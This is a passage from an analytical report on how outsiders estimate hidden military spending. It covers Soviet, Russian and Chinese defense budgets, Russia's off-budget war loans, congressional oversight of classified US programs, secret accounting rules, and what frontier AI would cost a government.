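Critics attacked the estimates from both sides. At least one Pentagon adviser had argued in 1975 that the true share was more likely 10 to 20 percent. Another critic pointed out that the revision also doubled the share of Soviet defense spending that went to equipment and construction. William Colby, the CIA's director, had told a congressional subcommittee that this share was about 20 percent in 1972, while the new figures put it at about 40 percent. Because the estimated total had doubled too, the estimated cost of equipment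 and construction was four times as high. The critic doubted that wrong ruble prices could explain the whole increase, and suspected that the CIA had also missed some of what it was supposed to count.

The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the dollar comparisons exaggerated Soviet strength. In 1983 the CIA conceded that it had overstated recent growth in Soviet military spending, because weapons purchases had hardly risen since the mid-1970s.

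In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the figure the government had been publishing. The CIA's estimate was still considerably higher. Documents that became available after the Soviet Union collapsed have not produced a figure that everyone accepts, and there may not be one. Walsh points out in *Expenditure Debate* that the military effort was spread over many ministries in a command economy. The state also set the prices of steel, electronics and labor, so even a complete set of Soviet accounts would not show what the weapons really cost. The CIA was right that the official figure was false and right to raise its own in 1976, but its earlier estimate had been too low by as much as the estimate itself.

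### Russia: subtraction with fewer numbers

Russia has not published detailed spending data since 2022, but it still publishes enough totals for subtraction to work. Cooper (2026), in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), shows that the original budget law for 2025 planned 41.5 trillion rubles of federal spending, of which 12.1 trillion, or 29 percent, was classified. The Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow, later estimated the share of actual spending. The Moscow Times (2026), in *War Spending Pushes Russia’s Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High*, reported its results, which the table combines with figures for early 2026 from Kluge (2026), in *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026*:

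| Period | Classified share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.1 percent |
| 2024 | 24.9 percent |
| 2025 | 28.6 percent |
| January to March 2026 | About 38 percent |

In the first quarter of 2026, classified spending was 4.9 trillion rubles out of a total of 12.8 trillion. One quarter does not reliably predict the whole year, since the government can pay its contractors early. But the first quarter of 2025 accounted for only about 28 percent of that year's classified spending. If 2026 follows the same pattern, classified spending for the year will be more than 17 trillion rubles, or about 40 percent of the planned budget.

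Cooper estimates the secret part of the defense budget from two official documents. In late December the Finance Ministry publishes a short "Budget for Citizens" with a total for each of the budget's 14 chapters. For 2026 the total for "National defense" is 12,121 billion rubles. The open items listed in the same chapter of the budget law add up to 2,934 billion, so the remaining 9,187 billion, or 76 percent, must be classified. Korsunskaya, reporting for Reuters on the draft of the same budget, put the classified share at 84 percent. The draft was larger than the final law, but that explains little of the gap of about a trillion rubles. The estimate also depends on which items the analyst counts as open.

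Russia puts some secret military spending in budget chapters other than "National defense". Cooper found 242 billion rubles of classified spending under "Social policy" in 2025 and 594 billion in 2026, and considers it clearly military. Between the draft and the final law for 2026, "National defense" fell by 810 billion rubles and "Social policy" rose by 735 billion. Anyone following only the defense chapter would have seen a cut, but part of that money may just have moved to "Social policy".

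Cooper then adds the open military costs from other chapters, such as pensions, housing and the National Guard, and gets almost 16 trillion rubles for 2025, or 7.5 percent of GDP. In December 2025 the defense minister, Andrei Belousov, put his ministry's spending at 7.3 percent. The two figures may be even closer than they look, because Cooper's total includes the National Guard and the Border Service, which do not belong to the Defense Ministry. Without them, his figure is 7.2 percent. Belousov could have been repeating a figure meant for the public, but he had no obvious reason to match a foreign researcher's calculations.

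The method is much weaker for a single agency. The Main Directorate of Special Programs, known as GUSP, protects Russia's leaders and main state institutions in an emergency, and its whole budget is secret. Before the war, Cooper could calculate it by subtracting the emergencies ministry's public share from the civil defense subtotal, which covered both agencies. The government now withholds that subtotal, so Cooper can no longer separate GUSP's money from other classified spending on national security, although outsiders could still estimate the national total to within a few percent.

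### Russia's bank loans

Subtraction can't find money that never enters the budget. Craig Kennedy, a former investment banker now at Harvard's Davis Center, argued in *Russia's Hidden War Debt* (January 2025) that Russia was paying for much of its war industry outside the budget. Kennedy noted that Russia was fighting Europe's largest war in 75 years, yet its federal deficits in 2023 and 2024 were below 2 percent of GDP. He concluded that companies were doing much of the borrowing for the state.

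The practice predates the war. From the end of 2010, banks gave arms makers state-guaranteed loans, which many of them could not repay. From 2016, the government bailed out these companies almost every year and recorded the cost in classified parts of the budget. In 2016, the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, told parliament that the loans had made it possible to rearm the military "within the allocations provided in the budget". Some banks grew reluctant to lend, but a law that Vladimir Putin signed on February 25, 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began, obliged them to lend to defense companies on terms set by the state.

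Nobody publishes a total for these loans, so Kennedy estimated it from the central bank's lending data:

1. He measured the growth of all corporate debt from July 2022 to November 2024. It was 36.6 trillion rubles ($446 billion), an increase of 71 percent.
2. He took the bank loans to 78 industries and picked out 15 that probably supplied the war. Four of them make arms, and the other eleven provide goods and services that an army at war needs.
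3. For a high estimate, he counted all the new lending to the 15 industries as war lending. For a low one, he counted all of it for the four arms industries but only half for the other eleven.
4. He compared the results with the defense budget for the same 29 months. The war loans came to between 72 and 118 percent of it.

On these figures, Russia's military spending was roughly twice what its budget showed. But the two estimates also reveal how much depends on the eleven other industries. Only their share differs between the two cases, so the difference of 46 percentage points must be half of their new loans. That makes all of their loans equal to 92 percent of the defense budget, and leaves 26 percent for the arms makers. If *w* is the part of the eleven industries' borrowing that was really for the war, then:

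war loans as a share of the defense budget = 26 percent + (92 percent × *w*)

If *w* is a quarter, the loans equal 49 percent of the defense budget. Kennedy thinks *w* is at least a half, because these industries' debts grew along with the arms makers' and kept growing in late 2024, when high interest rates had stopped most ordinary borrowing. This is reasonable evidence that many of the loans were subsidized, but weaker evidence that they paid for the war, since Russia subsidized other kinds of borrowing too.

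Kolyandr and Prokopenko replied within a week in *No, Russia is not on the verge of a banking crisis*. They put the growth of corporate loans since 2022 at $300 billion at most, and said that about two-thirds of it came from companies replacing foreign-currency debt with ruble debt. That would leave only about $100 billion of new borrowing for all purposes. They also noted that most new loans went to industries such as trade, transport and construction, and argued that civilian production would have suffered visibly if the war took 16 percent of GDP.

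*Strong growth in Russian bank lending continued last year* (2025), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), supports part of this reply. It found that companies' foreign debt fell by about $122 billion between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, and that they paid it down partly with loans from Russian banks. That sum is large but well short of two-thirds of $300 billion, unless companies also converted a great deal of foreign-currency debt inside Russia. According to BOFIT, the industries that directly support the war held a bit less than 10 percent of all corporate loans. *Russia's economy keeps driving its war, but it could break in 2026* (Belton and Dixon, 2025) cites an analysis that gives the defense sector nearly a quarter of ruble loans, or just over $202 billion. Both figures come from the same kind of data, and they differ mostly because they count different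 companies as defense.

Kolyandr and Prokopenko's most important objection is that the state's credit subsidies are already in the budget, so adding the loans to official spending counts some money twice. Money is counted twice when the state's payments to the borrower are used to repay the loan. Suppose a factory borrows 100 million rubles to make artillery shells, and the Defense Ministry pays it 100 million on delivery, which the factory uses to repay the bank. The shells have cost 100 million, but an analyst who adds the loan to the budget gets 200 million. If the ministry pays only 60 million and the factory can never repay the rest, then 40 million of the loan was hidden military spending.

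Kennedy's calculation measures all the lending, although the hidden spending is only the part that borrowers will never repay from their own earnings. But his critics are wrong if they mean that the budget already shows everything, because for a healthy loan it includes only the interest subsidy, not the loan itself.

Some of the losses have started to appear. Promsvyazbank, the state's bank for military procurement, set aside nearly 300 billion rubles for bad loans in 2025, about three times the 2024 amount, and became the first major Russian bank to report a loss for the full year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Bank Posts 2025 Loss Amid Rising Defaults* (2026). A European intelligence report warned that restructured loans and state support were hiding the banks' weakness, according to Cyprus Mail's *European intelligence report warns of explosive Russian banking crisis*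 (2026). But the banks as a whole were heading for record profits, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's banks head for a record $51bn year* (2026). In *Cracks in the wall (of Russian banking sector)*, Solanko found that borrowers had stopped repaying fewer than 4 percent of corporate loans and thought an acute crisis was avoidable. The official statistics may understate bad loans, because regulators relaxed the rules for loans to the arms industry. Belton and Dixon note that the central bank's figure for problem loans leaves those loans out.

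Kennedy seems to be right about how the scheme works but probably overestimates its size. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Rough times for the Russian economy* suggests that the war's total cost may be closer to 10 percent of GDP. Even the gap between that and Cooper's 7.5 percent is about 5.3 trillion rubles, or $65 billion, in a single year. The United States took most of a decade to spend that much, in today's money, on the B-2 while the bomber's budget was secret.

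Off-budget lending kept the spending out of the Finance Ministry's accounts but left evidence of it in the central bank's tables of loans by industry. Hardly anyone looked for military spending there until Kennedy came across the evidence while studying the debts of the gas company Gazprom.

### China's military budget

China announced a defense budget of 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion, for 2024. Nobody outside the government seems to think that this was all of it, but estimates of the true figure vary by hundreds of billions of dollars:

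| Source | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Official budget | $232 billion |
| SIPRI | $314 billion |
| US Defense Department | $330–450 billion |
| Fravel and colleagues | $471 billion |
| Claims that Fravel and colleagues dispute | About $700 billion |

Estimates vary partly because the official budget omits some items. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) describes SIPRI's method as top-down because it starts with the official budget and adds what is missing. The additions include the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, and some pensions and military research. The police and the coast guard have their own budgets, so the main question is whether they count as military.

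Research spending is harder to estimate. China funds much of its weapons development outside the defense budget, through civilian science programs, the industry ministry and state-owned companies. A state laboratory might study materials for both airliners and fighter aircraft, and no published figure shows how its budget is split between the two, so an analyst has to assume the military share.

The other main reason estimates differ is that analysts convert yuan to dollars in different ways. China's official budget is $232 billion at the market exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. But a yuan buys more in China than its dollar value would buy in the United States, particularly when it pays for people. The Lowy Institute's *Solving the puzzle of China's defence spending* notes that Beijing can employ more service members than Washington for the same money. Analysts sometimes use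 purchasing power parity, a conversion rate based on what money buys in each country. If 3.6 yuan buy as much in China as a dollar does in America, the same budget becomes $464 billion without adding any hidden spending.

The higher figure is a better guide to how many soldiers China can pay than to how much advanced equipment it can buy, because jet engines and computer chips don't cost half as much in China, even though haircuts do. Using one rate for everything therefore makes the high-technology part of the budget look too large.

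Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) argue in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* that the $700 billion claims misuse purchasing power and compare Chinese and American spending unfairly. Their shorter article, *China's Defense Spending* (2024), says these estimates include categories of Chinese spending without adding the same categories for the United States. Their own figure of $471 billion is about 36 percent of comparable American spending, which implies an American total of about $1.3 trillion. That is far more than the Pentagon's budget, so comparing their Chinese figure with that budget alone would repeat the mistake they criticize.

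Fravel and colleagues make a convincing case against the $700 billion figure, but their own figure of $471 billion is less exact than it looks. The article's appendix, *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (2024), explains that their method can produce a range of reasonable estimates and that they gave one number for simplicity. Their figure also measures something different from SIPRI's, which is converted at market exchange rates, because they also adjust for what the money buys.

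Much of the $157 billion gap between the two estimates comes from converting the same yuan at different rates, so the whole gap shouldn't be counted as money China could be hiding. Secret spending could be in the part that comes from money the official budget omits.

### What China's government spends on AI

China publishes no total for state spending on AI. Before 2019, American officials and commentators often claimed that it was tens of billions of dollars a year. In December 2019, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a provisional estimate from public budgets. They estimated how much of the money from the main research grant programs went to AI. For military research, they had to use much cruder assumptions.

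For 2018, they estimated that the government spent $1.7–5.7 billion on civilian AI research and $0.3–2.7 billion on military AI research, or $2.0–8.4 billion in total. They had only low to moderate confidence in these figures, but were more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research. Their work is now mainly of historical interest because it covered research and development, whereas much of the state's later support has gone into company shares, data centers and cheap computing.

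These newer kinds of support are harder to add up. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Two months later the government announced a venture capital fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan for AI and other technologies over 20 years. These totals are a poor measure of public spending. If a fund of 60 billion yuan invests evenly over ten years, it spends 6 billion a year. If the treasury provides a fifth of the capital and state companies and banks provide the rest, only 1.2 billion a year comes from the budget. The fund may also recover some of its money by selling the shares it bought.

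Local governments also subsidize computing. Several cities have issued vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity costs by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. An electricity discount may not appear in any budget as AI spending, because the power company or the province bears the cost. An estimate that adds national and local funds together can also count the same yuan twice, since national funds often invest in local ones.

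In June 2025 analysts at Bank of America estimated that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan in AI that year, including up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) from the government. The government figure is at least six times the Georgetown estimate for 2018. Spending has probably grown, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much, because the 2025 figure covers equipment and buildings while the 2018 figure covers research. No published estimate of China's secret military AI spending in 2025 or 2026 has comparable support.

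### From a total to one technology

The estimates get worse as they become more specific. The last column of this table divides the higher estimate by the lower one:

| What analysts were estimating | Lower | Higher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian military spending in 2025, share of GDP | 7.3 percent | 7.5 percent | 1.03 |
| Chinese military spending in 2024, SIPRI and Fravel and colleagues | $314 billion | $471 billion | 1.5 |
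| Soviet military spending, before and after the 1976 revision | – | – | About 2 |
| Soviet weapons and construction, before and after the revision | – | – | About 4 |
| Chinese state AI research in 2018 | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion | 4.2 |
| The military part of that research | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion | 9 |

The cases are too different for the exact ratios to mean much, but there is a simple reason for the pattern. An analyst who can't see a technology's budget usually estimates it by multiplying:

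spending on the technology = total budget × share for research × share of research for that technology

When an estimate is made by multiplying uncertain numbers, the range of possible answers widens with each one. Suppose a country's military budget is between $300 billion and $450 billion, research takes 8 to 15 percent of it, and AI takes 1 to 5 percent of the research. Military AI research then costs between $240 million and $3.4 billion, a 14-fold range. Knowing the total budget exactly would only reduce this to about ninefold, because most of the uncertainty comes from AI's share.

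A large new program could also make the multiplication misleading, because analysts usually take such shares from earlier years or from the public part of the budget. If a government put a tenth of its military research money into AI, an analyst who assumed a limit of 5 percent would estimate at most half the true amount, even if the total was accurate. The building-block method avoids this problem because it needs no budget total. For AI, analysts would count chips and data centers.

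## Who inside the state can see the money, and is the secrecy justified?

Foreign governments and outside analysts have to infer American secret spending from published totals, leaks and mistakes. Members of Congress can read many of the actual figures, though they can say little about them in public. The more sensitive a program is, the fewer members may see its figures.

### Who may read what

Congress first authorizes a secret program, setting out what it may do and how much it may receive, and then appropriates the money. The Congressional Research Service lists six committees that share this work: the House and Senate committees on armed services, appropriations and intelligence.

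The House and Senate divide intelligence oversight differently. The House intelligence committee oversees the National Intelligence Program (NIP) and shares oversight of the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) with the armed services committee. The Senate intelligence committee oversees only the NIP, as Best and Bazan explain. If officials moved the imaginary satellite Copper Finch from the NIP to the MIP without changing the satellite itself, a different Senate committee would become responsible for it.

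Any member of Congress may read the intelligence committees' classified annexes, but only in those committees' offices. Members can face punishment for revealing what the annexes contain. They can also ask the armed services committees about secret weapons, but in practice they have to know there is something to ask about.

Even legislators who know about a program may be unable to stop it. In December 2004 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told the Senate that his committee had tried for two years to end an expensive secret program, which he could not name. Newspapers identified it as a stealth spy satellite with a projected cost of about $9.5 billion. Other committees had kept it going, and Rockefeller could not explain to the rest of the Senate what was wrong with it.

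The appropriations committees have the strongest hold on the money. By law, intelligence spending needs specific authorization, but Congress passed no intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2006. Instead, it declared the money authorized in one sentence of the defense appropriation. According to Best and Bazan, this satisfied the law but gave the agencies much less guidance. The appropriators can also block transfers during the year. In June 2026 the House backed most of a $1.5 billion White House plan to pay for the E-7, a radar aircraft. It allowed a shift of classified Air Force funds but blocked a withdrawal from the Navy (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*).

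Each year the Pentagon must give the armed services and appropriations committees a report on its special access programs, including their costs. The Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement for a program if the report would harm national security, but must then inform the chairman and senior minority member of each committee. About eight of the 535 legislators therefore receive the information on the most restricted programs.

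Time also limits Congress's review of the Pentagon's classified requests, and the Congressional Research Service asks how much time and access members and their staff would need. A commission on defense budgeting recommended secure computer systems for sharing budget documents at every level of classification.

Auditors have more access than in 1977, when Congress's auditor had never fully examined the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). Since 2011, intelligence agencies have been under a directive to cooperate with Congress's auditor, though they can still withhold some sensitive information. The Pentagon also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Secretary can stop the inspector general's audits on national security grounds but must tell Congress.

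Auditors can't fully verify even the Pentagon's open accounts, which makes it harder for them to spot secret money hidden there. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the House's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, includes a proposal to use AI to help the department get its first clean audit opinion.

### Published accounts that officials may alter

Under ordinary accounting rules, the Pentagon's first full audits would have required it to publish some classified information. In 2016 it took this problem to the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which sets accounting rules for the US government. The board responded in 2018 with *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56). The standard covers the financial statements that agencies publish after spending money, not the budgets that Congress votes on.

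Suppose the Air Force spent $3.6 billion on satellites last year, including $600 million on Copper Finch, and $5.0 billion on aircraft maintenance. SFFAS 56 allows three kinds of change:

1. The Air Force may move the $600 million to another line. It then reports $3.0 billion for satellites and $5.6 billion for maintenance, and the total is still $8.6 billion.
2. It may leave out the whole office that runs Copper Finch, and another department may include that office in its own accounts. The Air Force's total falls to $8.0 billion and the other department's rises by $600 million.
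3. It may make other changes that the board allows in separate interpretations, some of them classified. These can also alter an agency's net results.

Every agency has to publish the same sentence saying that accounting standards allow such changes to financial statements, but no agency may disclose whether it has made any. Auditors with security clearances learn about the changes, and the altered statements still count as complying with those standards.

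Some commenters on the draft wanted agencies at least to admit when they had altered their accounts. The board refused, because this would have shown readers which agencies had something to hide and when they had started hiding it. The board also dropped a proposed requirement for records reconciling the altered figures with the true ones. It expected agencies to keep such records anyway and considered them a matter for auditors.

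The board said that agencies might otherwise have to classify their entire statements. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs* that agencies could now shift accounts in ways that might mislead. Government Executive reported in *Accounting Authority Finalizes Policy for Withholding Classified Budget Numbers* (2018) that the final policy disappointed critics who wanted full transparency.

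The board's argument is reasonable for a small agency whose secret work nobody suspects. It is weaker for the Air Force, which openly requests tens of billions of dollars in classified lines every year and would reveal little by admitting that it had changed its statements. Readers who saw a blank entry would know that something was missing, but a false entry makes them doubt the correct ones too. The Church Committee had made the same complaint about padded budget lines.

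SFFAS 56 mainly affects outsiders, who can no longer use published accounts to check where budgeted money went. It does not let an agency spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and it does not apply to the classified statements that cleared officials receive.

### The debate of 1977

By the 1970s officials had two main arguments for hiding even the total spent on intelligence. One was that changes in the total would reveal new programs, and William Colby gave the U-2 as an example. The other was that one disclosure would lead to the next. Colby pointed out that the secret atomic weapons program had a single line in the budget in 1947 and 15 pages of explanation by 1974.

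Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified at the hearings recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds Authorized for Intelligence Activities* (1977). He warned that a detailed breakdown of the intelligence budget would, over time, show adversaries which technologies the United States relied on and where to direct their countermeasures. But President Carter had told him not to object to releasing one overall figure, since citizens ought to know what their government did. Turner admitted that as an intelligence officer he would have preferred to release nothing.

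That May the committee voted nine to eight to publish the total. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) gives the reasons on both sides. Turner had testified that the total had shown no conspicuous bumps in the previous decade, and most witnesses thought that too many things affected it for an outsider to explain a change. The majority also argued that voters could not weigh intelligence against health or education without knowing what intelligence cost. Senator William Proxmire, who campaigned against government waste, said that agencies improve only when criticized, and that critics need information.

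The minority answered that trained analysts could combine the total with wages, building costs and known technology. Richard Helms, the former CIA director, said that one such figure in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, would have helped him enormously. But the CIA ignored the defense figure that the Soviet Union did publish, so a published total helps an adversary only if the adversary believes it.

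The full Senate never acted on the recommendation. The House intelligence committee studied the question in 1978 and unanimously found no persuasive reason to disclose anything. In 1983 it added that intelligence systems are unusually fragile, because an adversary may be able to defeat one just by learning that it exists. That is true of some systems, but the Soviet Union tracked U-2 flights for about four years before it could shoot one down.

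### What happened after disclosure

The government has published totals long enough to test these predictions. Officials released two totals and then stopped for nine years, so the first disclosures did not lead to an uncontrollable series of others.

Turner had told the senators that officials could "hold the line at one figure almost as well as" at none, and he was nearly right. Since 2007, the one required figure has grown to four a year, but the government still does not publish the budgets of individual agencies. FASAB noted in 2018, after a decade of published totals, that those amounts remained classified. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the 2013 leak.

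The argument about trends is harder to test, because any harm would probably be secret too. There is now a conspicuous bump in the MIP request for 2027. A foreign intelligence service may well be looking harder as a result, but it can't learn from the figure what to look for. The best evidence that such totals do little harm is that the Pentagon, whose officials know what the money buys, keeps publishing its own voluntarily.

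Disclosure has not done what Proxmire hoped either. Critics can learn almost nothing from a single total, which can't show that a satellite is late or a contractor is overcharging. Adlai Stevenson III, a senator who voted for disclosure in 1977, had predicted that it would give the public little real information.

Secrecy about the total therefore seems to have been unjustified, though ending it achieved little. The case for hiding an individual program is stronger, particularly one that an adversary could counter cheaply. But that doesn't justify keeping its cost from cleared people who might notice it is failing.

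### Two expensive failures

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealthy carrier-based attack aircraft, as a special access program. The contract capped the government's payments at about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the program was sound. About five weeks later the contractors told the Navy that the work would cost more than the cap and that they could not absorb the loss.

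Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, investigated and found that the program's cost reports had indicated a large overrun and that its managers had chosen optimistic forecasts. He blamed a culture that discouraged bad news and doubted that the problem was unique to the A-12. Cheney canceled the aircraft in January 1991, before any had flown, saying that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost. The government had already paid about $2.7 billion.

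The NRO's Future Imagery Architecture was a planned generation of smaller, cheaper spy satellites. Boeing won the contract in 1999 with a development budget of about $5 billion. In 2003 an official panel, led by the retired aerospace executive Thomas Young, judged the program underfunded, technically flawed and impossible to carry out as planned. In 2005 the government canceled the satellites that would have taken ordinary photographs but kept the radar satellites. Philip Taubman reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the loss was at least $4 billion and that estimates of the full cost had reached $18 billion.

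Young's panel also examined SBIRS High, a system of missile-warning satellites that the Air Force was building openly. The panel was just as critical of that program and blamed the trouble in both on many of the same causes: unrealistic estimates, too much emphasis on low cost, and too few experienced government engineers.

| Program | Secrecy | Early budget | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-12 | Special access | $4.8 billion limit | Canceled after about $2.7 billion |
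| Future Imagery Architecture | Classified | About $5 billion | Partly canceled, at least $4 billion lost |
| SBIRS High | Open | About $4 billion | Cost more than $10 billion, first main satellite launched in 2011 |

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main cause of these failures, since SBIRS High, an open program, went wrong in much the same way. The F-117A program was also at least as secret as the A-12 and produced a working aircraft. Three or four programs are too few to settle the question, however, and secrecy may have contributed to the A-12's problems. Its builders claimed that the government had withheld stealth knowledge it had gained from earlier secret aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not decide this claim without exposing military secrets. The lawsuit was settled in 2014, so nobody has tested the claim in public.

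Secrecy did delay outside criticism. The Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major weapons program goes far over budget. SBIRS High triggered it in 2001 and underwent a formal review. The law exempts highly sensitive classified programs, and the intelligence agencies had no comparable rule until 2010. Their reports still go to the intelligence committees, not the public.

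Earlier warnings might have saved some of the money, but SBIRS High kept getting more expensive after its review. With the A-12, people with full access to the figures ignored them. Because of the secrecy, few others could object, which mattered because the managers had reasons to stay optimistic.

### Moving the pass-through money

Pass-through funding makes the Air Force look better funded than it is. In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed moving this money into defense-wide accounts, starting with the fiscal 2020 request. The White House replied that the effects on national security needed further study. The House bill had no such provision, and the final law left it out, according to the Congressional Research Service. Further bills in 2020 and 2022 did not move the money either.

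August Pfluger, a Republican congressman from Texas and former fighter pilot, has since taken up the cause. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Pfluger, 2025) proposed giving the Pentagon 180 days to identify the money and transfer it, and keeping it out of the Air Force's budget from fiscal 2027. But the money was still in the Air Force's request for that year.

Pfluger's next attempt asked for much less. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Pfluger, 2026) would only have required the Pentagon to publish each military department's pass-through total every year. The Air Force already discloses its total, so the main gain would have been figures for the Army and the Navy. The House Republican Cloakroom's list for the 2027 bill includes seven Pfluger amendments, but not this one.

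All that remained was a request by Morgan Luttrell, another Texas Republican, for the Pentagon to give a briefing on how it uses and reports the money. The House Armed Services Committee included it in *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #5* (2026) in June. *Pfluger Secures Big Wins in Defense Bill*, from Pfluger's office, lists a briefing of this kind among his successes. The House passed the bill in July, but the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

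The security objection has some merit, because moving the money could reveal where it had been hidden. If an Air Force line called "Selected Activities" lost $5 billion in the year the pass-through money left, anyone comparing the two budgets would know what the line had contained. Steven Aftergood located the NRO's money in 1995 with a similar comparison. But the disclosure would happen only once, and the Air Force already publishes the overall amount.

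Committee interests probably matter as much as security. The Director of National Intelligence planned to take the NIP out of the Pentagon's budget, but Congress used the fiscal 2012 defense appropriation to forbid any spending on the change. The subcommittees that write that bill would have risked losing control of tens of billions of dollars. The Air Force's supporters gain most from reform, but the Army and the Navy have little reason to support a change that would make the Air Force's budget look smaller.

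### What Congress can learn about secret AI spending

Congress has shown more interest in the Pentagon's AI policy than in the cost of its secret AI work. One amendment to the House's 2027 bill would require the Pentagon to publish summaries of its twice-yearly reports on policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The House Republican Cloakroom's description of the amendment does not mention spending.

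Another amendment would add "other transaction agreements" to the government's public spending website. These are contracts outside the usual purchasing rules, and the Pentagon used one in 2025 to buy AI from OpenAI for up to $200 million. This would make unclassified AI contracts easier to track, but classified ones would presumably stay off the site.

A legislator on the right committee can probably find a classified AI program that has its own budget entry. AI spending under another entry, such as a satellite's image-analysis software or a data center listed as general computing, would be harder to find. There seems to be no public evidence that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies give Congress a single total for classified AI. Without one, a member would have to add up entries that several committees oversee, and the sum would still omit any AI program that the Secretary of Defense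 had reported only to the committees' leaders.

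## Would the cost of frontier AI fit inside a secret budget?

In 2026 the United States could probably hide the cost of adapting an existing AI model to secret data, and of building a model some months behind the best. Matching the leading developers would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. That is less than the country's published total intelligence budget, but about ten times the usual yearly change in its secret budgets.

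### What the leading developers spend

Most of the cost of frontier AI is computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, an annual rate of just under $40 billion, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's costs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 at $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. That implies a 2025 bill of about $17 billion, which is consistent with OpenAI's reported payments to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. OpenAI reportedly spent $34 billion in total in 2025 and paid close to half of it to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

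Anthropic's spending on computing has roughly quadrupled every year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's has tripled, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments run for about two decades, but the total is roughly eight times what the United States spends on intelligence in a year.

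The cost of one training run is harder to find, because the leading developers don't publish it. It would also understate what a state needs, because a developer runs many experiments, some of which fail, before the final run that produces a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found this to be true of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If it is also true of Anthropic, which spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, its final runs that year cost less than about $2 billion in total. If half of Anthropic's current computing is for research, the limit for a year of final runs is now about $10 billion, and a single run should cost a good deal less. A government that budgeted only for the final run would have less than half the money it needed for computing.

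Another way to measure the cost is to price the data center. The usual unit is a gigawatt of electrical power for the servers, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the up-front cost of one gigawatt, including chips and buildings, at $38 billion. Other estimates differ:

| Estimate | Up-front cost of one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Bernstein, a research firm (2025) | $35 billion |
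| Epoch AI (2026) | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | $44 billion |
| Nvidia, the chip designer (2025) | $50–60 billion |

The Bernstein and Nvidia figures come from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), which reports Bernstein's view that Nvidia was probably referring to later, more expensive chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the $44 billion figure, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware.

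Running the data center is cheap by comparison, at about $0.9 billion a year. Most of that is electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the servers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. At those rates, one gigawatt of capacity uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $590 million at 8.34 cents each. Maintenance, technicians, water and taxes make up most of the rest.

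Research staff are expensive, but they cost much less than the computers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, $6.8 billion of it on computing and the other $2.9 billion on staff and everything else, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which charts Epoch AI's figures. Companies pay staff partly in shares, which a government can't offer, so a state would have to pay more in cash or accept that some of the best researchers would go elsewhere.

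### Buying or renting

A state that buys a one-gigawatt data center in a single year has to find $38 billion that year. If it rents the same capacity, it pays smaller sums for as long as it needs the machines. Under one contract, Anthropic reportedly rents computing from xAI, a rival developer, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year (Smalera 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*).

Renting costs more in the end, because the price has to cover the owner's profit and the risk that the customer will leave. About half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was for short-term capacity. The company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

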